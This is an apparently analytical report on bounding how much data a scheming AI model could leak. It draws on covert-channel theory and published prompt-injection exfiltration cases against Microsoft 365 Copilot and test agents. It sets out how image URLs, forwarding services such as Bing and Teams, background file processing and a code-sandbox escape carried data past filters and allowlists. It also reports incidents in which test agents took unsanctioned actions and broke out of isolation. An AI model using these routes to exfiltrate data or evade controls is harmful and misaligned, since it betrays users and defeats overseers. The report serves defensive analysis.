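# Using research on data leaks from AI systems to bound what a scheming model could leak

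## Human attackers, scheming models and the ways data gets out

Companies now build products around large language models. Many of these products can read private documents, search the web and send messages for their users, so they can leak data. Security specialists call this exfiltration. The glossary entry *Exfiltration* (Open Source Security Foundation, 2025) defines it as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", a definition taken from the US government's catalogue of security controls. Researchers have published many ways to exfiltrate data from products built on language models.

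In nearly all of that work, the attacker was human. By late November 2025, the software developer Simon Willison had gathered 41 blog posts on the subject in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, though not every post reports a new leak. The collection's definition covers only attacks in which a person tricks a chatbot into revealing private information. It excludes leaks that a model starts by itself, so the collection is not evidence that such leaks don't happen.

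A defender who runs a capable model inside a company network, or who has to approve the plan, may fear that kind of leak and want a figure for the most the model could get out in a day. The obvious place to look is the published record. Each case in it is a demonstrated leak, which establishes that at least that much is possible. The defender needs an upper bound, a limit that no sender can exceed while the stated assumptions hold. The question is whether a record of leaks directed by humans can supply one when the sender is the model. The answer matters most for small secrets, such as passwords and cryptographic keys, where leaking a few hundred bits does harm. A 256-bit key fits into 64 ordinary characters, so an estimate that is too low by one line of text can miss a whole key.

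### The parts of a language model application

The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software surrounds it. The application assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, notes from earlier sessions, and any documents found along the way. Some of the model's output goes to tools, which are functions that the application runs at the model's request, such as a file search or an email program. The rest goes to the client, the web page or app that displays the answer. Developers call the product an agent when the model chooses its own series of tool calls. The network boundary surrounds all of this and separates the machines an organisation controls from everyone else's. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes much the same arrangement and attaches a security risk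 to each component.

Suppose an office manager asks a company's AI assistant when the contract with a cleaning firm ends and what the firm now charges. The client passes the question to the application, which adds it to the context after the developer's instructions. The model writes a request to search the company's files. The application checks that the manager may read the contract, runs the search and adds the contract to the context. The model then requests the price page on the cleaning firm's website. To fetch the page, the application sends a web address across the network boundary, then adds the page's text to the context. The model writes an answer that includes the address of the firm's logo. To display the logo, the manager's browser requests it from the firm's server, which sends data across the boundary a second time without the manager clicking anything.

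An outsider could have learned something here even though nothing has gone wrong. The cleaning firm's server now holds a record of which addresses somebody asked for, when, and how often. Egress means all data leaving a defined boundary, whether permitted or not, and the company permits both of these requests. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST uses *information exchange* for data that crosses a system's boundary to serve "a mission or business function", which includes this permitted traffic. A channel is any observable effect of a system from which an outsider can learn something, such as the requested address or the pause between two requests. Exfiltration can therefore happen within permitted egress, when the company allows a request but would not have allowed the data in it.

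Closing the boundary altogether would block too much useful work. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining the code that agents run, calls network access "essential but dangerous". Agents need it to download software packages, for instance. Even with a closed boundary, data could leave through the model's answer, which a person reads. In *L3M*'s (2026) design, machine-checked proofs cover what an agent's tool calls can do, but no permission governs what the model writes to the user or what the user then pastes elsewhere.

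### Prompt injection

Instructions and documents reach the model as one run of text, and human attackers exploit this. Anyone who can edit the cleaning firm's price page can add a sentence addressed to the assistant, and the model may act on it as though the manager had typed it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines this attack, called prompt injection, as one where "data meant only to be read is obeyed as an instruction". If the planted text causes the model to send data out, this is a human-directed leak.

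The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by marking form entries as data, so that the database never interprets them as commands. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. Databases are designed to treat commands and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and has no inherent way to separate instructions from data. Developers can train models to give priority to their instructions, or label outside text as such. Both measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

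David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. He therefore advises assuming that someone will confuse the model, and using ordinary software to limit what it can then do. Describing the model this way also assumes that it is loyal, since a confused deputy does harm only when someone else intends it.

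### Scheming and the model adversary

Carlsmith (2023) dropped that assumption in *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked whether a model might perform well in training because doing so would bring it power later, and he used "schemer" only for a model with that motive. Such a model would have to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It would also have to care about consequences beyond the period over which training rewards it, and expect that scoring well now would win power, for itself or for other AIs, to pursue those later ends.

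Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model of somewhat better than human ability that understands its own situation, if developers trained it on varied real-world tasks by the standard methods of the time. He said he was "pulling a number from my gut", and he assumed that nobody would have strong tools for reading a model's internal reasoning. He gave two main reasons why a model might not scheme. Training might keep changing a model's goals however well it performed, which would remove much of the reason to scheme. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could make the model perform worse and so lead training to select against it.

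In this report, a scheming model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. This definition is looser than Carlsmith's, but it is enough for bounding leaks because the size of a channel does not depend on why the sender uses it. Carlsmith also pointed out that models outside his narrow category can behave like schemers. For example, a model that cares only about its reward on the current task may still fake good intentions to get it.

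The model adversary is a threat model, a set of assumptions about who attacks and with what means, in which the AI system itself tries to send data out. The model already has whatever access its work requires, and it can choose its words, its tool calls and their timing to help the leak. Carlsmith wrote that protecting a laboratory from the models it uses internally is most like protecting it from employees. Planning for this adversary doesn't imply that any model now in use behaves this way.

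The evidence on real models is mixed. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it did not believe its model Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, although it had observed that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Two incidents followed in July, and no human attacker directed the models in either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under test got past their isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets.

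Both sets of tests ran with safeguards reduced or switched off. AISI concluded that its agents had acted to complete the task it had set them, but could not tell how far they believed the situation was fictional. This behaviour is quite different from that of a model with hidden long-term aims, but it shows that an agent can overstep its limits without an outsider prompting it to. In August Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026). According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, one reader's paraphrase of the same risk assessment, the company found examples of misalignment but no evidence of covert misalignment, and had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the AISI incident.

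### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. Access controls can limit the service to the data the customer gives it, but they don't stop it from passing that data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would work for any program, whatever it did.

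He also noticed that leaks are harder to detect than bad work, because a service that does its job badly produces wrong results, while one that leaks usually leaves no sign. Operators can be slow to notice a breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later.

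So the program was the suspected leaker from the start. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a document about an early time-sharing operating system, calls such a program a "trojan horse", meaning a useful program in which the author has hidden code that steals from whoever runs it. These programs leak on behalf of the person who wrote the leak into them. A scheming model would have no such author, but it would also be inside the boundary and entitled to read the secret.

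Lampson worked through a list of possible leaks and sorted them into three kinds. Each has a counterpart in a language model application.

| Kind of channel | Example from 1973 | Counterpart in a model application |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file that the program's owner can read | A shared document or saved note that an outsider reads later |
| Legitimate | The bill for the service, which the owner must see | A web request that the product exists to make |
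| Covert | The program's effect on how busy the machine is | The timing of requests |

The bill is a legitimate channel because the owner has to receive it, but a dishonest service can encode data in the amounts. Lampson estimated that a strict format would limit this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. The load on the machine is a covert channel, one that nobody meant to carry information. It is noisy, but Lampson observed that with suitable coding, a service that has any effect on the load, however small, can send a message reliably, though it may take a long time.

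NIST's current official definitions classify channels a little differently. They count signalling through stored data (a *covert storage channel*) and through response times (a *covert timing channel*) as covert channels, and use *overt channel* for a path designed for authorised transfer. The general entry for *covert channel* specifies that the two cooperating parties break the security policy without exceeding their access authorisations, so both would pass a permissions check. A message hidden in the wording of a permitted answer is different because it travels through a legitimate channel.

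Present products are far from confinement in Lampson's sense. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, but many agents store facts and preferences from one session to the next, as Díaz and colleagues note. Lampson dismissed total isolation, in which a program cannot call any other program, as impractical even in 1973. Under his more workable rule, masking, the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. A customer can work out a bill in advance, but someone who asks an assistant to research a question on the open web cannot list beforehand every address it will need.

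Blocking channels one at a time also requires a complete list of them, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to compile one for a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding approach of bounding each covert channel's capacity, which is the most information it can carry reliably.

A human attacker has to get text in front of the model and rely on the model to act on it, so a defence can focus on the text. David C relays one such rule, that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. This rule doesn't restrict a scheming model that reads only trusted files, because the model keeps its full privileges and needs no instructions from anyone. Some defences work against both human attackers and scheming models. The *L3M* design, for example, treats the model as untrusted,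 assumes that the hijack succeeds, and relies on the permissions on the model's tools to limit the damage.

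## What an upper bound on leakage has to state

Lampson's less demanding option was to accept some leakage and bound the amount. Besides the number of bits, a usable bound has to state the time period, the channels, the secrets, the recipients, the assumptions and the chance that more leaks. For example, a security officer might report that in any 24 hours, the office manager's assistant reveals at most 1,000 bits about the company's passwords and keys to all outsiders together through its web requests and answers. The officer would add that, provided the software limiting the assistant's output works as designed, the chance that more gets out on any day is at most one in a million. Without these details, nobody could check or rely on the claim that "the assistant can leak at most 1,000 bits".

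| Part of the claim | How the claim fails without it |
|---|---|
| The data protected | 1,000 bits is a trivial part of the contract archive but nearly four 256-bit keys. |
| The boundary | The officer counts web requests, and the key leaves in an answer that an employee pastes into an email. |
| The receiver | The officer counts what one website learns, and the model sends different data to ten. |
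| The period | 1,000 bits a day becomes 365,000 bits in a year. |
| The assumptions | A fault in the limiting software lets longer requests through, and the figure no longer applies. |
| The chance of error | A limit that holds on 99 per cent of days fails on three or four days a year, and a whole key could leave on any of them. |

Assumptions about trust are easy to overlook. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, leaves out channels that only a system's administrators could use. Gligor reasoned that an organisation has to trust its administrators anyway, and that they have easier ways to leak. A bound that relies on this exclusion would not cover a model running with an administrator's privileges.

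### Showing a leak and ruling one out

One example can prove that a channel leaks. An upper bound on how much it leaks is much harder to establish, because it must hold for every possible sender, including one with a better method than anyone has tried.

*Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) shows this difference in small pieces of real software, including parts of the Linux operating system with known leaks. Heusser and Malacaria used a tool that searches a program's possible runs for evidence that it leaks more than a chosen limit. Finding such evidence proves that the program exceeds the limit, but finding none shows only that the limit holds for runs up to the length searched, unless the tool also proves that no run is longer. They confirmed leaks in four parts of Linux, each between 63 and 237 lines long, and for three of them proved that the official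 patch closed the leak. A language model has far too many possible runs to search them all, so a bound on its leakage has to rest mainly on the simpler software around it.

Most published results are single examples of leaks. Suppose researchers have shown three leaks from the same product, at 10, 20 and 50 bits per request. If all three can operate in one request without interfering, the product can leak at least 80 bits per request. If they compete for the same space, the evidence shows only that it can leak at least 50. Either figure is a lower bound, because it leaves out any channels nobody has found and any faster ways of using the known ones.

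Even a careful study of each channel can miss a leak that appears only when the channels are combined. *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* (Browne, 1994) describes a system with two secret inputs and three public outputs, all binary. Each output is 0 or 1 equally often, whatever the secrets are, and any pair of outputs is just as uninformative. But the three outputs together follow a different distribution for each combination of secrets. If the secrets stay the same for long enough, an outsider who records all three outputs can work out both. An analyst could correctly find that every smaller channel has zero capacity, add up these capacities, and wrongly conclude that the system is secure.

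Browne's remedy was to test whether a set of channels is complete, meaning that they jointly carry as much information as the system's entire output, so adding more channels cannot increase the total. Covering everything an outsider can observe therefore matters more than the number of channels listed. In the example, an analyst with a short list that covers all three outputs has a complete set, but a colleague could list more channels and still have an incomplete set by omitting one output.

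### Entropy and capacity

The unit for these amounts comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about something. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a randomly generated 256-bit key has 256. A password picked at random from a list of 1,024 words has only 10 bits for a receiver who has the list, however long the words are. The amount of information a defender must protect therefore depends on both the size of the file and what the receiver already knows.

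Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, applied the same theory to leaks. If X is what the sender puts into a channel and Y is what the receiver observes, the information that gets through is the drop in the receiver's uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after the receiver sees Y. Capacity is the largest value of I(X;Y) that the sender can reach by changing how often it uses each input. If every use of the channel takes the same time, dividing the capacity by that time converts it from bits per use to bits per second.

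Suppose a sender transmits 0s and 1s, and noise flips 11 per cent of them at random. The channel's capacity is then about half a bit per digit sent. Shannon proved that, with suitable coding and a long enough message, a sender can get arbitrarily close to this rate with arbitrarily few errors. No code can keep errors that rare at a higher rate. Noise therefore slows a leak without stopping it, as Lampson had observed of leaks through the load on a shared machine.

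A defender also has to be sure the noise will be there. Gligor reported that other programs running on a machine could reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75 per cent, but not on every machine or at all times. He therefore told system developers to calculate the maximum rate assuming that only the sender and receiver were present.

### The log₂ N ceiling

A defender who knows nothing about the noise or the sender's code can still count outputs. Suppose that in one use a system can produce N outputs that the receiver can tell apart. Entropy is highest when all N are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. The information that passes between secret and output is the same whichever of the two one starts from, so

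I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N

The system reveals at most log₂ N bits per use. This holds for every sender, because the derivation makes no assumption about how the sender chooses among the outputs.

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Geoffrey Smith, 2009) gives a simple example. A program holds a secret 32-bit number and publishes its last five bits. Each of the 32 possible outputs is consistent with 2²⁷ secrets, so the observer learns 5 bits and remains uncertain about the other 27.

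The ceiling can be far above what an honest program reveals. Heusser and Malacaria considered a program that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password and answers yes or no. With two outputs, the ceiling is 1 bit. But the answer is almost always no, so the program reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. A program that knows the password and can choose its answer freely can reach the ceiling by using yes and no to report one binary digit of the password. Similarly, an adversarial model that can choose freely among all N outputs can send the full log₂ N bits.

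The difficult part is counting N, the number of outputs the receiver can tell apart. If the receiver can tell in which second of a minute a yes-or-no answer arrived, the system has 120 outputs rather than two, and the ceiling rises from 1 bit to 6.9. Silence also counts as an output. Over n uses there are at most Nⁿ possible sequences of outputs, so the ceiling for the whole period is n log₂ N bits.

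This figure is very large for ordinary text. If a model can choose each token freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, the ceiling is 16.6 bits per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens could carry about 16,600 bits, or 64 whole keys. Getting a much lower figure for free text requires assuming that the model's choice of tokens is restricted.

### Averages and single guesses

Smith wrote about quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input. Most researchers in the field then measured this with averages based on Shannon entropy. He objected that an attacker often wants to know the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try, which these averages don't measure.

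He compared two programs, described here with a 256-bit key. One publishes the whole key if its last three bits are zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise publishes a fixed number. The other always publishes the key's last 33 bits. By Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 32.2 bits and the second 33, so the second looks slightly worse. But an attacker who sees the first program's output has at least a one-in-eight chance of knowing the key, compared with one chance in 2²²³ of guessing it from the second program's output.

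Smith proposed measuring leakage by min-entropy, which converts the attacker's best chance of a correct guess into bits. The two programs score very differently on this measure, and also when we count their possible outputs. The program that sometimes publishes the whole key has just over 2²⁵³ possible outputs, which gives an upper bound of 253 bits, while the other program's upper bound is 33 bits.

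The log₂ N ceiling also limits guessing directly. Seeing the output can multiply an attacker's best chance of a correct guess by at most N. An attacker who cannot see the output can pick one of the N possible outputs at random and make the guess that would suit it. This attacker picks the true output one time in N, and so succeeds at least 1/N as often as an attacker who can see it. The same ceiling covers other kinds of harm, such as learning part of a secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites the "miracle" theorem, which shows that min-entropy capacity also limits leakage under any other rule for scoring what an attacker gains.

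An attacker who can test many guesses is more likely to succeed. If at most b bits leak from a random 256-bit key and the attacker can try 2ᵍ guesses, the chance of success is at most 2 to the power b + g − 256. With 200 bits leaked and 2⁴⁰ guesses, about a trillion, the chance is at most one in 65,536. With 216 bits leaked and the same number of guesses, the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees any protection. A limit of 255 bits would be almost worthless, since an attacker could guess the one remaining bit.

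### The Orange Book's thresholds

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense began to evaluate computer systems against its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, grades covert channels by "bandwidth", in bits per second. It classes more than 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that rate, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device printed it. It considers less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings because many slow channels are deeply embedded in a system's design and could be expensive to remove. The guideline also recommends that, wherever possible, operators should be able to audit channels that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

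Gligor's guide explains how to apply this. A system's developers search for channels, calculate the maximum rate of each, and then remove, slow or monitor it. Evaluators check the developers' analysis. On an IBM computer running the Secure Xenix operating system, one channel had a maximum rate of 0.512 bits per second. That is within the acceptable range, though fast enough to call for auditing. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take a little over eight minutes.

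The thresholds also apply to one channel at a time. Ten channels of 0.9 bits per second would each pass, but together they could carry 9 bits per second. Gligor noted that the Orange Book did not require developers to consider channels in combination, but advised them to do so.

Gligor also pointed out that no particular security policy justified the thresholds, and that a tolerable rate depends on the data. In one of his examples, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images at a time. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak each image, so it could leak 18 in an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection. He considered this threat negligible. In his other example, a system generates 64-bit keys, each in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits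 per second. The tolerable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

### The small-message objection

Moskowitz and Kang, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued that even a correct capacity figure can mislead. Capacity is the rate a channel can sustain over unlimited time, and a short message may be finished long before that rate applies.

They imagined a noiseless channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one unit of time, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The long-run rate falls towards zero, so the channel's capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 units of time. If one unit is a millisecond, 20 bits take about 17 minutes and 30 bits take about 12 days. This channel could reveal a short PIN, but not a 256-bit key in any practical time. Their other example, a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its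 first unit of time and only noise after that, also has zero capacity but is more worrying for keys.

Gligor called such channels transient and noted that capacity calculations do not normally apply to them. He thought they mattered if they could leak a large volume of data, but even a small volume can be enough to leak a small secret.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion" to the capacity figure. Whoever sets the limit decides how many bits may leak, in how much time, and how accurately. Accuracy matters because a garbled message may still do harm, as when an attacker receives most of a key and guesses the rest. The number of bits and the time correspond to the amount and the period in the officer's claim. They left the limits to be set for each system, and suggested stricter ones for more sensitive data.

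### A key and a terabyte of weights

The same leakage rate can be harmless for one kind of data and disastrous for another. Suppose a defender has established that a model's output can carry at most 0.01 bits of hidden information per token, and the model writes 10 million tokens a day. The 0.01 figure is chosen for easy arithmetic, and real rates depend on the system. The defender wants to protect a 256-bit key and a terabyte of weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a trained model.

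| Data | Size in bits | Tokens needed | Time at 10 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 256 | 25,600 | Under 4 minutes |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁴ | About 219,000 years |

This bound is reassuring for the weights even if it is far too low. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, stealing them would still take about 2,190 years, or about 219 years for a compressed copy a tenth of the size. But even without that increase, the bound allows 100,000 bits a day to leak, which is enough for 390 keys.

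It also matters whether 0.01 is a ceiling or an average. Over a 1,000-token answer, it comes to 10 bits. A model would also average about 10 bits per answer if it wrote out the entire key in about one answer in 26 and revealed nothing in the others. A defender who had measured only the average could not rule this out.

Replacing the key every hour would not shorten the period enough, because the model writes about 417,000 tokens an hour, which could carry some 4,200 bits, or 16 keys. To keep the hourly leak to 100 bits, the defender would have to cut either the number of bits leaked per token or the number of tokens that leave by a factor of about 42.

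## An inventory of the published channels

To count the outputs that outsiders can tell apart, a defender has to know every place where an output can leave the system. Published leaks are a useful start because each reveals a component that sent data out of a real product or a test system.

Researchers usually describe an attack in order, first how the planted text reached the model and then how the data got out. The two parts need different fixes, since a better filter on incoming email doesn't block any of the routes by which data leaves. A scheming model doesn't need planted text to leak data, so to put an upper bound on what it could leak, the defender can ignore how the text got in and sort the cases by the component that made the outgoing request.

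| Sender | What an outsider can observe | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The client, which loads an image | The image's full address | Which addresses does the client load without a click? |
| The user, who follows a link | The link's full address | Can the model choose the address behind a link? |
| A tool that makes a web request | The address and anything sent with it | Which sites can the tool reach, and do any of them forward requests? |
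| The name-lookup service (DNS) | The site name that the system looked up | Does a blocked request still cause a lookup? |

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, publishes catalogues of attack methods that can supply some of these rows. The first row corresponds to *LLM Response Rendering* in MITRE D3FEND. This entry covers answers containing private data that disappears from view when the client renders the answer, that is, turns the model's text into the page the user sees. The client loads images without a click, so an attacker whose server holds the image can read the private data from the address the client requests.

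The entry gives the defender a sender and an observable effect, but no product, safeguard or rate. The part of the page that would link this attack to other items in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, is still empty. The defender has to fill in the rest. For the office manager's assistant, the row would record that the browser loads the cleaning firm's logo from the firm's server, that the firm sees the image's whole address, and whether anything stops the model from adding 64 characters to it. MITRE describes an adversary who gets the model to write the address, but the browser would load the image the same way if the model acted alone.

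### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described it as the first "zero-click" flaw in a major AI application, meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

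The flaw exposed everything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the names of the user and the organisation, and anything Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites or Teams chats. Restricting Copilot to employees did not help, because the attacker never had to log in.

Microsoft relied on three safeguards, which Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, examined one by one:

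- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It did not recognise the email as an attack. Ravia noted that good collections of real prompt injections, which developers need to train such a classifier, are scarce.
- A filter removed external links and images from Copilot's answers. It recognised the most common way of writing them and missed others.
- A content security policy, which is an allowlist that a web page gives the browser, restricted the sites from which the browser could load images. The browser obeyed it and contacted only a Microsoft Teams service. But that service would fetch other addresses on request, and so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

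Ravia counted Copilot's citations as a fourth safeguard, because naming the documents behind an answer might have alerted the employee to the strange email. The attacker could suppress the citations too.

Of the three main safeguards, the classifier would be irrelevant to a bound on what a scheming model could leak, because it checks only what comes in. The filter and the allowlist act on what goes out, and EchoLeak got past both for reasons unrelated to the model's motives.

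Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's account both appeared on 11 June 2025. Aim withheld the details until Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers. For at least three months, though, the product had a working leak channel that was on no public list, and Aim knew of no setting that would have let a customer's administrators close it.

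### Repairs for images and links

Some of Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak restricted what Copilot reads. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly let customers keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These changes protect against outside attackers but would not limit a model that composed an image address itself.

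A client that never loads remote images removes this sender. Users lose logos and charts from the web, and the model can still write a link in the image's place.

A less drastic fix is a proxy, a server that fetches images for the browser and so hides the user's network address from the outside server. But a proxy that fetches whatever address the model wrote still delivers any data in that address, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. A safer proxy serves only copies it stored before the conversation began, so the outside server receives no request. An intermediate design fetches images live, but only from a fixed list. If the list holds 1,024 images on one outside server, each choice of image can reveal up to 10 bits under the log₂ N ceiling, and the timing of the requests may reveal more.

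Restricting destinations with an allowlist leaves two gaps. The owner of a permitted site still sees every address the browser requests from it, so if the cleaning firm is on the list, the firm can read anything the model adds to the logo's address. A permitted site may also forward requests to sites not on the list. The defender therefore has to know what each listed site does with requests, which takes much more work than checking who owns the site.

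Unlike an image, a link sends data only when someone clicks it. The first version of EchoLeak needed the employee to click a link, but the researchers then found that an image made the click unnecessary. A product can remove external links from answers, or show the full address and ask for confirmation. Someone who sees the address can judge whether the site is familiar, but can hardly tell whether the characters after the site's name are a document number or part of a password, especially if the model has encoded it. An employee who follows only one link a day could still send out a whole key, because a web address has plenty of room for its 64 characters.

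Removing the clickable link leaves the address as plain text, which the user can still copy. Some chat programs load a preview of any link that appears in a conversation. For those programs, the link belongs in the first row of the checklist, because the program sends the request before anyone clicks.

### SearchLeak

Researchers at Varonis, a data security company, disclosed another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2026. According to *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), it began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's search page treated text in the link as an instruction, searched the employee's email, calendar and files, and wrote an answer containing an image.

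Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. The image allowlist permitted requests to Microsoft's search engine Bing, and a Bing service then fetched the address on the attacker's server.

SearchLeak needed a click only to deliver the instruction to Copilot. Once Copilot began to answer, the data left without further action by the employee. A defender who listed SearchLeak among leaks that depend on users following links would misclassify it, and might rely on careful employees to limit an outbound channel they do not control.

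Taler's demonstration sent out the subject line of one email. That is very little data, but the subject lines of automated emails often contain login codes, and a random six-digit code is only about 20 bits. Copilot could search anything the employee who clicked had permission to access.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, relayed in its advisory *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* that there were no reports of criminals using it. Taler advised other companies to clean a model's output as it is displayed and to check their allowlists for any site that fetches addresses supplied by users.

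That second piece of advice would have been useful a year earlier. When Ravia described EchoLeak in 2025, he printed the whole image allowlist, which had about 30 entries, including Bing. The Aim researchers had searched the list for services that would forward a request and found two: one in SharePoint, which required the victim to accept an invitation, and the one in Teams. A reader who treated every entry on the list as a possible exit, rather than only the published Teams case, would have had Bing on the checklist before SearchLeak.

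### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak team, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more leaks from the same product. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes all three as zero-click. Each began with an email that the employee did not have to open, and Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of them.

| Leak | Component that sent the data | Action by the victim | Fixed |
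|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The browser, then Teams | None | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | The browser, then Bing | One click | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | The browser, then Bing | None | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated files | Microsoft's background file processing | None | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Copilot's code interpreter | None | 17 September 2026 |

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates for ReLeak. Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so each repair took between four and sixteen weeks.

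The image leak used Bing again, five months after SearchLeak became public. Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak, but the browser could still load an image through Bing, and Bing could still contact an outside server. The new version no longer needed the employee to click.

In the second leak, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background and contacted the outside address. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), reports that in Cato's tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

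A separate service made the request after the file was written, so this leak fits none of the four rows in the checklist. No client displayed an image, no user followed a link, and the tool that wrote the file contacted nobody. The people who listed Copilot's tools might not have thought of the separate service as part of Copilot. The checklist needs a fifth row for anything that later processes what the model has written, such as a service that indexes files or prepares previews of them. A company can strip outside addresses from generated files, or stop its background services from loading outside content. Either fix still leaves the risk that someone opens the file and follows a link in it.

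The third and most direct leak came through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs model-written programs in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to everything outside it. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that no network traffic could enter or leave such a sandbox. The Cato researchers got past the isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft first rated the flaw's severity 7.4 out of 10, then raised it to 8.6. A defender who had relied on the documentation would have wrongly estimated that this channel could leak nothing.

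### Tools that contact the web

Many agents need tools that can reach the web, and these tools can send data that never appears in the agent's answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a February study from the online marketplace eBay, therefore judged leaks by network traffic instead of visible text. The researchers built a self-contained test system around an agent that could read pages and make web requests. One server supplied pages with planted instructions, and another recorded every outgoing request that carried the secret data.

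In these tests, the user asked only for a summary of a page. To prepare it, the system automatically loaded a preview that included the page's title and metadata, a description that human visitors do not normally see. This text entered the context alongside the secret. If the agent followed the planted instruction, it sent the secret out and then wrote an ordinary summary.

Across 480 runs, the probability that data leaked was about 0.89. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, checks on the agent's visible answer detected nothing. When the attack split the secret across several requests, the study's measure of leakage in a single request fell by 73 per cent, and the attack got past simple content inspection. A low figure per request is therefore reassuring only if the defender also limits the number of requests, because the receiver can combine the pieces.

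The figure of 0.89 is a poor guide to commercial products. Lan and colleagues used a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, placed the secret directly in its context, and gave it almost no standing instructions. These choices made success more likely. But their attack instructions were simple and undisguised, and a determined attacker would try harder. The result about visible answers should apply more widely, because the answer and the web request are separate outputs, and someone who examines only the answer cannot see what went into the request. The exact percentage for that result depends on the checks they used.

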